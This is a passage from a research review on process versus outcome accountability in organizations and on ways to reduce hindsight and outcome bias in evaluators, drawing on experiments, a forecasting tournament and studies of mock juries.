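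The escalation result has not replicated well. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) copied Simonson and Staw's materials and procedure as closely as possible and found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second attempt, with more participants and a stronger manipulation, also found no effect.

Escalation itself may also be weaker than psychologists once thought. Staw first demonstrated it in 1976, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two later attempts to repeat that study, one with mixed results and one that failed. The failed attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found that its 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation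 of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. Accountability can't reduce an error that people aren't making, so failures to find the original effect may result as much from weak escalation as from weak effects of accountability.

An earlier study found that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) tested which kind of accountability was responsible, but neither kind had any effect in two experiments. The same researchers ran the failed escalation experiments, so it would be useful for another team to test both results.

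### Phones, bugs and cues that add up

Before these failures, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had argued in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that process accountability helps only with certain tasks. In their experiments, participants played a marketing manager and predicted how popular various phones for elderly people would be. The phones differed in features such as colour, size, shape and keyboard layout, and participants learned from feedback how these features related to popularity.

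The process group expected to see one of the phones again and justify how they could determine its popularity. Their evaluation depended only on the quality of their argument, while the outcome group's depended only on accuracy. Process accountability improved predictions when each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity (an "elemental" task), but not when the effect of one feature depended on the others (a "configural" task).

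Two formulas from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments make the distinction clearer. Their participants estimated how poisonous a bug was from four visible features, such as the length of its legs, each with a value from 0 to 5. In the elemental task, the bug's toxicity was:

$$y = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$$

One more unit of the third feature always adds two units of toxicity, so a person can work out a weight for each feature and add everything up. In the configural task, the toxicity was:

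$$y = \frac{4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + 2x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4}{8.5}$$

Here, one more unit of the third feature adds only about 0.2 if the other features are all at zero, but about 9.1 if they are all at five. Few people could work out such a rule from examples. They can more easily remember bugs they have seen and judge a new one by how much it resembles them.

De Langhe and colleagues concluded that process accountability helps people work out and apply rules but does not improve judgment from memory. This seems plausible because a rule is much easier to justify than a feeling that something looks familiar. Patil and colleagues say in their review that outcome accountability improved performance on the configural tasks, but de Langhe and colleagues reported only that the advantage of process accountability disappeared on those tasks.

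Sluga repeated the elemental task with participants from the same pool, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large and the statistical evidence was much weaker. Sluga also found some evidence that the process group could afterwards describe more accurately how the features related to popularity. The process group's confidence was no better calibrated than the outcome group's, which doesn't match the result of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's first experiment.

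These experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so a difference in performance could mean that explaining one's method helps, that answering for results hurts, or both. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore included a control group that didn't have to justify anything. In the first of two experiments, 144 people judged 250 bugs in the configural task, with feedback after each one. After 20 randomly chosen judgments, one group had to explain the judgment well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Another group only had to state how much each feature contributed, in case putting a judgment into words had an effect of its own.

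Everyone then judged new bugs without feedback. On a scale from 0 to 50, the typical error was 6.2 units for people who had justified their judgments and 5.5 for the control group. This difference was small compared with the variation between people, and the data were about five and a half times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the second experiment, 110 people did the elemental task, where justification should have helped if de Langhe and colleagues were right. The typical error was 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without, and the data were about 11 times as likely if justification did not improve judgments as if it did.

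Justifying their judgments did not change people's strategies either. In the configural task, 49% of those who did seemed to be adding up the features, compared with 44% of the control group. In the elemental task, the figures were 78% and 87%. The only visible effect was slightly lower confidence just after people explained themselves.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability makes people worse at elemental tasks, so process accountability looks good in comparison. Their experiments can't establish this, because no group had outcome accountability alone. Everyone also earned points for accuracy on every bug, so even the control group had a reason to care about results. Having to justify only 20 of 250 judgments may also have been too little to change anyone's habits.

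### A forecasting tournament

Most of this research took place in a single session, with tasks for which the experimenters knew the best method. The largest test of accountability, by contrast, was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and is reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could update their forecasts at any time before the answer was known.

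The forecasters first completed 90 minutes of training in skills such as checking how often similar events had happened before and reviewing their past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or mixed accountability, working either alone or in teams of about 13. The outcome group's goal was accuracy by any method. The process group learned that they would be judged on how well they went about forecasting, and that bad luck on a question could not lower their score. For the mixed group, process and accuracy counted equally.

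The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two halves. Chang and colleagues based the first half on what accurate forecasters had done in the previous three years of the tournament. For people working alone, it counted four things: forecasts per question, links in their explanations, news stories opened on the site, and "key comments" written to explain their forecasts. The forecasters knew in general how this half worked but not which measures it used.

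Other forecasters, who were not competing with the participants, supplied the second half by rating each key comment from 1 to 5 for how useful it was to their own forecasts and how well it applied the training. On average, about 11 people rated each comment, without seeing the writer's name or probability estimate. Chang and colleagues then corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient.

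To measure accuracy, they used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p_{\text{yes}} - o_{\text{yes}})^2 + (p_{\text{no}} - o_{\text{no}})^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to each answer, and *o* is 1 for the answer that turned out to be right and 0 for the other. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives the right answer a 75% chance scores 0.125, someone who says 50% scores 0.5, and someone who is certain of the wrong answer scores 2.

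Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the result. They also recorded how often raters who read a key comment changed their forecasts because of it.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Comments that changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Mixed | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. The outcome group scored about the same as someone who always gave the right answer a 63% chance, and the process group about the same as someone who always gave it 59%. The difference is modest (0.23 standard deviations) but unlikely to be due to chance.

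The gap was smaller for individual forecasters. People in the process group had slightly worse Brier scores on average than people in the outcome group, but the groups didn't differ significantly on a second measure of accuracy. Errors partly cancel out when forecasts are averaged, so the larger gap between the groups' averaged forecasts might mean that members of the process group tended to make the same mistakes, although Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

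Individuals held accountable for process and those held accountable for outcomes were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted this later lead, expecting people to learn what worked, but they had also expected the process group to do better at first, because good guidelines protect beginners from obvious errors.

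### Why did the process group fall behind?

The guidelines themselves don't seem to have been at fault. Forecasters who reported using more of them were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong under all three kinds of accountability, according to *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, which accompanies the article. But this doesn't show that using them improved accuracy, since keen forecasters may both follow advice and make better forecasts. The same problem affects the first half of the process score. Opening many news stories may have been a sign of interest in the question until it earned points.

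Chang and colleagues think that process accountability made people stick to standard practices, while outcome accountability left them free to experiment. That would explain why the gap grew. But the groups also received different feedback. Everyone learned how the questions turned out. The outcome group also received an accuracy score each time a question closed, about three times a month, while the process group received a process score once a month and didn't see its detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. The outcome group therefore had more practice with the measure Chang and colleagues used to compare the groups.

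More people also dropped out of the process group, which complicates the comparison. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. If those who left were unusually good or bad forecasters, this would have affected the results. Another complication is that the supplement's sample letter to process forecasters begins by saying that they will be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, before describing the process scores. This may just be a copying mistake in the supplement, but if the real letters included that statement, some members of the process group may have misunderstood their task.

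The article also concludes that accountability of any kind is better than none, which is harder to accept. A group without accountability scored 0.411, far worse than a comparable outcome-accountable group at 0.282, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched. The group without accountability also had no training, though that probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well without it. A more serious problem is that this group received no feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effect of answering to someone from the effect of learning how one is doing.

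The tournament does show that outcome accountability can work well over several months with many questions and clear answers. People can learn from results under these conditions because luck evens out over a hundred questions. Someone who makes one large decision a year learns much less from its outcome, and process accountability may suit them better, though the tournament did not test this. It also tested only one way of scoring process, and Chang and colleagues admit that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap.

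### What the forecasters shared

Besides accuracy, the tournament measured how comments affected forecasts. The process group's comments were 29% more likely than the outcome group's to make a rater change a forecast. About 85% of all changes were improvements, and the average improvement was the same size whichever group wrote the comment. So every 1,000 readings of the process group's comments led to about 90 better forecasts, compared with about 70 for the outcome group's.

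People who must defend their reasoning have to put it into words, which makes it more useful to others. An organization that wants its staff to learn from each other might therefore accept slightly worse forecasts in exchange for better explanations. But the tournament suggests that it might not have to choose. Individual members of the mixed group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and the mixed group's comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

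### Can the evaluator tell?

Most of the experiments in this section tested whether process accountability makes people think better, which is a separate question from whether evaluators can recognize good thinking. Being asked to explain their work might make people more careful, and so improve it, even if the evaluator has poor judgment. An evaluator who recognizes good reasoning perfectly might also have no effect on people who already reason as well as they can. Many of the experiments did not need a competent evaluator, because participants only had to expect an evaluation.

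The tournament has evidence on both questions, because 105,216 ratings of 9,812 comments can be compared with the writers' accuracy. Forecasters whose comments got higher ratings were more accurate on average, but the correlation was only 0.27. If ratings and accuracy both follow a bell curve, choosing the higher-rated of two forecasters would identify the more accurate one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The raters judged whether comments were useful, which isn't quite the same as predicting who would be right, and they couldn't see the writers' probabilities. Still, they had training, and each comment had about ten independent ratings.

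The ratings of the comments ranked the three groups in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. On the five-point scale, comments scored 0.17 points higher in the process group and 0.14 points higher in the mixed group than in the outcome group. Most of the process group's advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for comment length and the number of training concepts the writers said they had used. Raters could see how long a comment was, but not which concepts its writer had ticked. A longer comment may well contain more useful information, but its author isn't necessarily a better forecaster.

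Hoffmann and colleagues also scored each justification by how much information it gave about the bug. This score did not predict how accurately the person had learned to judge in either experiment. Participants mostly mentioned superficial features. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that people may have little insight into how they make such judgments. If so, even an honest explanation can mislead an evaluator about how someone reached an answer.

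## When organizations can judge how work is done

The raters in the forecasting tournament could only weakly identify the accurate forecasters. How well anyone can identify good performers depends partly on the kind of work. Since the 1960s, organization theorists have tried to work out which jobs a manager can judge by watching how people do them.

### What an evaluator has to know

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) starts with a puzzling difference in staffing within the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department had only 22 employees, including three managers, and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored the parts and filled customers' orders needed about 1,400 people, including about 150 managers.

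Ouchi argued that competition between suppliers spared the purchasing department much of the checking it would otherwise have had to do. A buyer with three or four quotes didn't need to know how each supplier made the part, and a supervisor could check the buyer's choice mainly by its cost. In the warehouse, foremen had to watch people pick and pack, and compare what they saw with a set of rules.

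Watching only helps a foreman who knows what the workers ought to be doing. Ouchi calls this knowledge of the transformation process, meaning knowledge of which actions produce the result the organization wants. Judging by results requires something else, a reasonably precise way to measure them. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four combinations:

| | The organization knows which actions work | It doesn't know |
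|---|---|---|
| **It can measure results** | Apollo Moon programme: judge actions or results | Fashion boutique: judge results |
| **It can't measure results** | Tin-can factory: judge actions | Research laboratory: judge neither |

If every worker and machine in the tin-can factory follows the right steps, the manager knows the cans are good without looking at any. Nobody can write such steps for a boutique's dress buyer, but the owner can check how many dresses sold and how much the shop had to mark down the rest. In the Apollo program, engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the astronauts came back. Ouchi expects an organization that can judge either the steps or the results to choose whichever is cheaper. A single Apollo failure would have cost so much that it made sense to have hundreds of ground controllers watch every step.

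Research laboratories are hard to evaluate because nobody can list the actions that lead to a breakthrough, and it may take 50 years for people to appreciate a discovery. Ouchi thought such organizations had to rely on "clan" control. They hire people whose training has given them the right values, then use rituals, such as tough seminars and journal articles, to reward them for showing those values. This lets organizations manage people without judging their work. Ouchi wrote that the rituals remind people what they are trying to do "even if they can't tell whether or not they are achieving it."

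A manager may also know exactly how staff should treat customers but not be there to watch them. Eisenhardt (1985) addressed this problem in *Control* by combining Ouchi's scheme with agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. In agency theory, a firm can pay for information about its employees' behaviour, for example by hiring more supervisors or requiring more reports. If that costs too much, the firm can pay employees for results instead, but they then bear the risk that bad luck will cut their pay.

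Eisenhardt suggests that with enough reports and layers of management, a firm could evaluate behaviour even in the most difficult jobs. This seems too optimistic, because a supervisor with a perfect record of the work still has to know which actions were good. Top Go players could see the whole board when AlphaGo played Move 37, but they misjudged the move.

### How 54 shops paid their staff

Eisenhardt tested these ideas on 54 small shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco. The main question was how "programmable" the selling was, meaning how far a manager could reduce it to set steps. Eisenhardt counted selling as less programmable if staff gave customers more help, customers put more effort into choosing, each sale took longer and new staff needed more training.

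In 33 of the shops, staff earned a salary or an hourly wage. In the other 21, at least 30% of their pay was commission. Shops with less programmable selling were more likely to pay commission, and this was by far the strongest predictor. Shops where managers could watch staff easily tended to pay salaries, and so did small chains, for which commission is expensive to administer. Together with a measure of business risk, these factors correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops (83%). Guessing that every shop paid a salary would have been right for 33 (61%).

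The 83% is somewhat inflated, because Eisenhardt classified the same shops that had supplied the data for the model. There is also another explanation for the main result. Where customers need a lot of help, a good salesperson makes more difference to sales, so commission may be worth paying even if the manager can judge the selling well. The study also doesn't show whether shops are right to pay people as they do. Eisenhardt chose retailing because competition should push shops towards efficient practices, but an intelligence agency faces much less of this pressure.

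### What each system costs

Even where an organization could use either system, both have drawbacks, which Patil and colleagues describe in their 2014 review. Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, employees usually know which procedures their managers approve of. It is safest for them to follow those procedures, even bad ones, because if things go wrong they can say they followed the rules.

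Some people may only pretend to follow the prescribed methods. School administrators, for example, could claim to use the best teaching methods while test scores fail to improve. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, also report a worry that analysts will spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour instead of studying the outside world. A 2007 directive for American intelligence analysts listed eight standards. Seven covered matters such as describing sources, expressing uncertainty and arguing logically, and only the last concerned accuracy. An analyst could probably meet the first seven and still be wrong most of the time.

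Rewarding results can reward luck, and it gives people a reason to cut corners or manipulate the figures. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying in advance for services, which hurt the company as a whole. Intelligence analysts could do something similar by answering more easy questions or relabelling their errors as "almost right".

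Results can also mislead when nobody is cheating. A correct warning looks wrong if people act on it and prevent the disaster, as may have happened with the Y2K computer bug at the start of 2000. An organization that ignores methods may also not know how to repeat a success, because nobody recorded what produced it.

Whether managers prefer to judge people by process or by results seems to depend more on trust than on either of Ouchi's conditions. Patil and colleagues describe research by Tetlock and others in which American managers wanted to judge people by results when they distrusted them. Conservative managers wanted this for public school teachers, and liberal managers wanted it for companies' hiring of minorities. When managers learned that a group had been gaming its targets, those who trusted the group blamed the targets, while those who distrusted it blamed the people and wanted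 stricter targets.

### Too much obedience and too much improvisation

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested whether process and outcome accountability push people towards opposite errors. They used a multiple-cue probability-learning task, in which people learn to predict something from several clues that are each only partly reliable. Process accountability encouraged people to stick too closely to the rules (excessive conformity), while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far from the rules (excessive deviation).

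A made-up example shows why both are errors. Suppose a rule for choosing between two answers is right 80% of the time, and the exceptions are pure chance. Someone who always follows the rule will be right 80% of the time. Someone who tries to guess the exceptions, and so departs from the rule on a random fifth of occasions, will do worse:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Now suppose conditions change and the rule is right only 40% of the time. Doing the opposite would then be right 60% of the time, so following the rule is no longer the best policy. Neither system can therefore be best for every task. Patil and colleagues likewise conclude from these experiments that the benefits of process accountability depend on how good the prescribed rules are and how much uncertainty is unavoidable.

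Two earlier experiments fit this pattern. According to Patil and colleagues' review, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found in 1986 that people accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them. Chang and colleagues describe a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which pilots accountable for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed than pilots accountable for process.

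The benefits also depend on a group's norms. In two further studies in the 2017 article, self-focused norms reduced the effect of process accountability on conformity, and other-focused norms reduced the effect of outcome accountability on deviation. *Systemic incongruity* (Patil, 2014), a doctoral dissertation, reports a similar pattern in two experiments. Both errors were easier to control when process accountability was combined with individualist values, or outcome accountability with collectivist ones. The dissertation and the article may share some experiments, so they may not be independent evidence.

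*Punctuated incongruity* makes the theoretical case for such deliberate mismatches. It argues that employees can cope with conflicting signals and that the conflict prompts them to question their assumptions.

### Judging without a standard

An experimenter can call conformity to a rule "excessive" because the experimenter designed the task and knows how good the rule is. The head of a research laboratory who sees a scientist ignore the usual method can't tell whether the scientist is being reckless or insightful. Even if the results are years away, the head has to rate the work, and may be tempted to judge it by how likely it seems to succeed.

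Suppose one scientist has an easy project with an 80% chance of success, and a sensible choice of method raises this to 82%. Another has a hard project with a 5% chance, and an ingenious choice of method raises this to 20%. If success is equally valuable in both, the second choice was much better, because it added 15 percentage points rather than two. An evaluator who rates the choices by the resulting chance of success will prefer the first, which would be prospective outcome bias applied to someone else's decision.

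The shops Eisenhardt studied relied more on actual sales when selling was hard to reduce to steps. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, past results helped define good process. Using past results this way is sensible, but it is not the same as predicting how the current case will turn out.

Evaluators may also adopt their organization's standards. In a field study in Patil's dissertation, supervisors whose workplaces combined process accountability with collectivist values preferred employees who conformed, while those whose workplaces combined outcome accountability with individualist values preferred employees who deviated.

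None of these studies tested whether evaluators with neither a standard nor a result rate work by its expected success. That idea is inferred mainly from Lewis and Simmons's experiments, in which people were choosing for themselves. In Ouchi's account of research laboratories, organizations instead rely on training, values and custom. Evaluators could easily use both approaches, since a scientist with the right training may also seem more likely to succeed.

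The evaluator's knowledge probably matters too. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* proposes that in complex work, such as developing information systems, knowledge of the task is a key factor in which type of control is used. If so, evaluators who know little about a task should rely more on expected success than experts do. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same records without the results.

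Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that even a fully rational evaluator will sometimes reward bad actions over good ones if imperfectly informed. For example, an engineer may know that the better of two designs will look risky to her manager, and so choose the worse one to win approval. If nobody had been judging her, she might have chosen the better design. Training the manager to avoid outcome bias would not solve this problem, because its cause is the manager's lack of knowledge.

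### Mixing the two systems

Process and outcome accountability tend to fail in different ways, so an organization might combine them. Some financial firms do this with guidelines on risk-adjusted return on capital, which limit the risks employees may take with the firm's money but reward them for maximizing returns within those limits. Tetlock and Mellers point out that under this system an employee can get rich by being right but can also be fired for making "too much money" by breaking the limits.

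Another method is to add a process score to a result score, as the tournament did for its mixed group. Suppose that both scores measure the quality of someone's work, each with its own random error, and that the errors are unrelated. If the variances of the errors are $\sigma_P^2$ for the process score and $\sigma_R^2$ for the result score, the most accurate average gives the process score this share of the weight:

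$$w = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

If luck makes the result's error variance four times that of the process score, the process score should get 80% of the weight. The weighted average then has 20% less error variance than the process score alone, so even a noisy result helps a little. If the evaluator knows almost nothing about the work, $\sigma_P^2$ is very large and nearly all the weight should go to the result, as in the boutique.

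This calculation depends on the errors being unrelated. If evaluators know the result when they rate the process, outcome bias will make the process score partly reflect the result, and the average will count luck twice. The tournament largely avoided this problem because raters used the comments to improve their forecasts while questions were still open.

The calculation also assumes that people don't change their behaviour in response to the scores. Patil and colleagues warn that mixed systems often have the drawbacks of both. In research on teams, people with both individual and group rewards tended to concentrate on one goal and neglect the other. Competing goals can also delay decisions. The tournament is the best evidence against this worry, since its mixed group kept most of the advantages of both systems. But Chang and colleagues tried only equal weights, and they say the right balance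 will depend on the people and the task.

*Organizational control and project performance* surveyed Australian construction contractors and information services firms, and found support for eight of nine hypotheses about how different types of control interact and affect performance. However, a survey can't easily show that the controls caused the performance, because successful firms may be able to afford more elaborate controls.

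A subtler objection is that a mixed system might only exchange one kind of error for another. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts who must decide which countries are secretly spreading nuclear weapons. When the evidence is ambiguous, pressure not to miss a culprit produces more false alarms without making analysts any better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, rewarding results as well as process could reduce conformity but increase reckless deviation by just as much.

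Patil and colleagues suggest that how managers treat people may matter more than the exact mixture of process and outcome accountability. Their hypothesis, which is plausible, is that employees who feel respected and believe their work matters will abandon bad rules under process accountability and pay attention to methods under outcome accountability.

The case for combining measures of process and results is weakest in work such as laboratory research, where an organization can measure neither well. Ouchi warned that relying on precise measurement in these conditions would systematically reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour. Averaging two poor measures would not remove that danger, especially if people can learn to game both.

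## Which corrections have been tested, and which need a known result

Better scoring systems still depend on the people scoring. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested several ways to reduce evaluators' bias, mostly with volunteers playing jurors or doctors reading written cases. Nearly all of these evaluators knew at least roughly how the case had ended.

### Telling judges to ignore the result

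The easiest remedy to try is a warning. In *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, Peters (1999) describes an experiment in which Fischhoff told people that earlier participants had exaggerated how much they would have known, and asked them to do everything they could to avoid doing the same. The warning made no significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski list other remedies that failed, including urging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers.

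In their own flood trial, the warning was more specific. The judge asked some participants at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and at the end reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. Among participants who heard these instructions, 14 of 25 (56.0%) found the city liable, compared with 15 of 26 (57.7%) among those who did not hear them.

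Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, argued that such warnings fail because they come too late. He gave 132 people recruited online one of two short cases. In one, a student's fake burglary gave his roommate's grandfather a heart attack. Before reading the case, half were warned that people overestimate how likely an event was when they know it happened, and were told to read the facts like someone who doesn't know the outcome. The warned group put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the rest.

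This is the most encouraging result for warnings, but Conklin had no group that judged the cases without knowing the outcome. If people who didn't know the outcome would have said 50%, the warning overcorrected. Telling people that their estimates tend to be too high may also lower any estimate, biased or not. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's study gave the first part of the warning before any witness spoke, although participants had already heard about the flood.

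The wording may matter more. Conklin describes a study by Clarkson and colleagues in which a definition of hindsight bias did not help mock jurors evaluating an auditor. A longer version that gave examples of things the auditor could not have known, and called it "certainly inappropriate and unfair" to use them, did help. Most participants in the large online replication of the bypass experiment thought that results should count, so some people may need persuading that they shouldn't. But firm instructions don't always work. In a study by Mandel, mock jurors in a patent case still showed hindsight bias after being told not to consider the inventor's solution when deciding whether it had been obvious.

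Focusing on the process doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees to mark the reasoning in six written cases. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and gets worse because of a clot in the other. The pass mark was 6 out of 10, and supervisors gave identical reasoning an average of 6.26 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly.

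About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written comments concerned the process. When the supervisors marked the trainees again after writing these comments, the gap was the same. An organization that checks its evaluators' comments could easily conclude, wrongly, that they are judging the process.

### Hiding the result

Hiding the result from reviewers prevents both hindsight bias and outcome bias, and some medical researchers already treat it as good practice. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for reviewing research on a score for patients with possible heart problems, explains why. Part of the score depends on how suspicious the patient's history sounds. Someone scoring old records who knows that a patient later had a serious cardiac event may call the history "highly suspicious", which makes the score look better at predicting such events than it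 is. The plan suggests measuring this bias by comparing studies that hid the outcome from assessors with studies that didn't.

Hiding the result may help even when the reviewers are experienced. According to *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the medical blog St Emlyn's, Banham-Hall and Stevens found in 2019 that clinicians were much more critical of identical care in some cases when the patient died, though not in a case of chest pain. Senior clinicians were as biased as junior ones, unlike the senior doctors in Liaw and colleagues' survey.

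Van Sassen and colleagues say that hiding the outcome until supervisors have given feedback is neither feasible nor desirable in everyday practice, because knowing it leads to more specific feedback about the process. Their experiment doesn't support the claim about specificity, since every supervisor knew an outcome and the comments were about equally specific whether it was good or bad. Their suggestion to separate the mark from the written comments is better. A hospital could have one doctor mark the reasoning without knowing the outcome and another use the outcome for teaching.

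Courts can hide part of the result from the jury by splitting a trial. The jury first decides whether the defendant was at fault, and hears about the extent of the damage only if it finds fault. Peters reports that in a 1963 study by Zeisel and Callahan, defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of split ones. In a simulation by Horowitz and Bordens, splitting the trial reduced plaintiffs' wins from 87.5% to 62.5% of cases, but the plaintiffs who won received more money. If awards rose by 40%, defendants would pay as much on average as before.

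Matt Groebe, then a doctoral student, tested how much of the bias a split trial removes and published the results in 2011 in The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials. He adapted Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case for college students. Some students decided before any flood whether the town should require a bridge operator. Others judged the town after a flood, and only some of them were told how bad the damage was.

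| What participants knew | Decided against the town |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened yet | 41% |
| A flood had happened, but not how bad it was | 54% |
| A flood had happened, and how bad it was | 95% |

(For the first group, the figure is the share who wanted the town to require an operator.)

Hiding the severity removed 41 points of the 54-point gap between the first and last groups. The remaining 13-point gap was not statistically significant, and Groebe concluded that splitting the trial had essentially eliminated the bias. That conclusion is too strong, because the article doesn't give the number of participants and a small experiment can easily miss a gap of that size. Estimates of the chance of a flood did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the severity of the damage probably affected the verdicts directly rather than by making the flood seem more foreseeable.

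The outcome is harder to hide from real juries. Jurors can guess that somebody was hurt, because otherwise there would be no trial, and Conklin points out that an injured plaintiff may have to testify in a wheelchair. Peters worries that reforms may remove only the biases that favour plaintiffs. In one California study, only one in ten patients injured by negligence made a claim, so harsh verdicts may partly make up for the many cases that never reach court.

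A judgment made without knowing the result can also be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. Hiding the result from reviewers also deprives them of any legitimate evidence it contained.

### The result that jurors imagine

Groebe's second experiment tested what happens when jurors fill in the missing result themselves. All participants read the split-trial version, which left out how bad the damage was. One group first read about a flood that did little damage, then wrote about the "most likely" damage to the plaintiff's shop. The other first read about the recent destructive floods in Nashville, then wrote about the "most severe" damage the shop could have suffered. In the first group, 52% found the town liable, compared with 76% in the second.

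Neither group had learned anything about the damage, but their verdicts differed by 24 percentage points. This is some of the most direct evidence that people judge a decision by a result they have only imagined. If the imagined damage caused this gap, hiding the result protects the decision maker only if the judge imagines a mild one.

Another possible explanation is that reading about Nashville made floods seem more likely or more costly in general. If participants thought a flood could cause more damage, the Hand formula would give them a proper reason to demand more precautions. The experiment also had no group that imagined nothing, so it can't show whether picturing severe damage made people harsher or picturing mild damage made them more lenient. Everyone knew that a flood had happened and had to imagine only how bad it was, so the experiment needs repeating with participants who don't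 know whether anything went wrong.

### Comparing decisions, and judging before the result arrives

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, had participants evaluate a person whose fair intentions led to a bad outcome, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Those who saw both gave more weight to the outcomes, although the researchers had expected the side-by-side comparison to help people notice that the person with the worse result made the better choice. The extra weight on outcomes also affected whom participants rewarded and punished, and how people recommended dividing money between investment managers.

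One likely reason is that a difference in outcomes is easier to see than a difference in intentions. Comparison may work better when the decisions are identical, because then only the results differ. That may be why so many of Baron and Hershey's participants gave both versions of a case the same rating, though some were just repeating an answer they remembered.

In their last experiment, Sezer and colleagues drew attention to people's intentions before revealing the outcomes. This helped participants who were comparing two people to overcome outcome bias. It suggests examining and rating a decision before learning its result.

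Gino, whose earlier work on outcomes and ethics failed to replicate, was also an author of this paper, but the other three authors stated on Many Co-Authors that she was not involved in collecting data for any of its experiments. Zhang said that she and Sezer collected and analysed all of the data.

A rating written down in advance stays the same after the result is known, but the rater's opinion can still change, as it did for many students in Baron's card game. The main benefit of an early record is that an organization can keep using it. If a reviewer gives a decision 7 out of 10 before learning that it failed and 4 afterwards, a manager can compare the two ratings and ask what the reviewer learned from the failure that justifies the lower one. A good answer would be a fact about what the decision maker knew or did.

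### Explaining how it could have gone otherwise

Hindsight bias comes partly from building a story that leads to the known result, so psychologists have asked people to build stories that lead to other results. Kamin and Rachlinski cite successful experiments in which people had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported them. They suspect that their own instruction failed because people only had to think about alternatives. But writing about alternatives isn't always enough either. According to Conklin, Lowe and Reckers found less hindsight bias in mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes, while Anderson and colleagues found that considering alternatives made no difference to practising state judges.

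Asking people for too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), used Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. They told students that one side had won and asked them for either two or ten ways the other side could have won. A control group wasn't told who had won. The table shows the average probability each group gave to a victory by the reported winner.

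| Group | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Told, no alternatives requested | not tested | 58.2% |
| Told, two alternatives requested | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Told, ten alternatives requested | 75.9% | 68.0% |

(In the first experiment, students estimated the other side's chances, so the table subtracts their answers from 100%.)

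In the second experiment, knowing the winner raised estimates by about 10 points. The increase was about 20 points among students who tried to list ten ways the war could have gone differently, even though they came up with almost nine on average. They found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues think they took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. This mirrors the earlier finding that people show less hindsight bias when they struggle to think of ten explanations for what did happen.

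Students who listed two alternatives showed about six points of bias, compared with ten points for students who listed none. The six points did not differ significantly from either ten or zero. The experiments were too small to tell whether a list this easy to write helps a little or does nothing.

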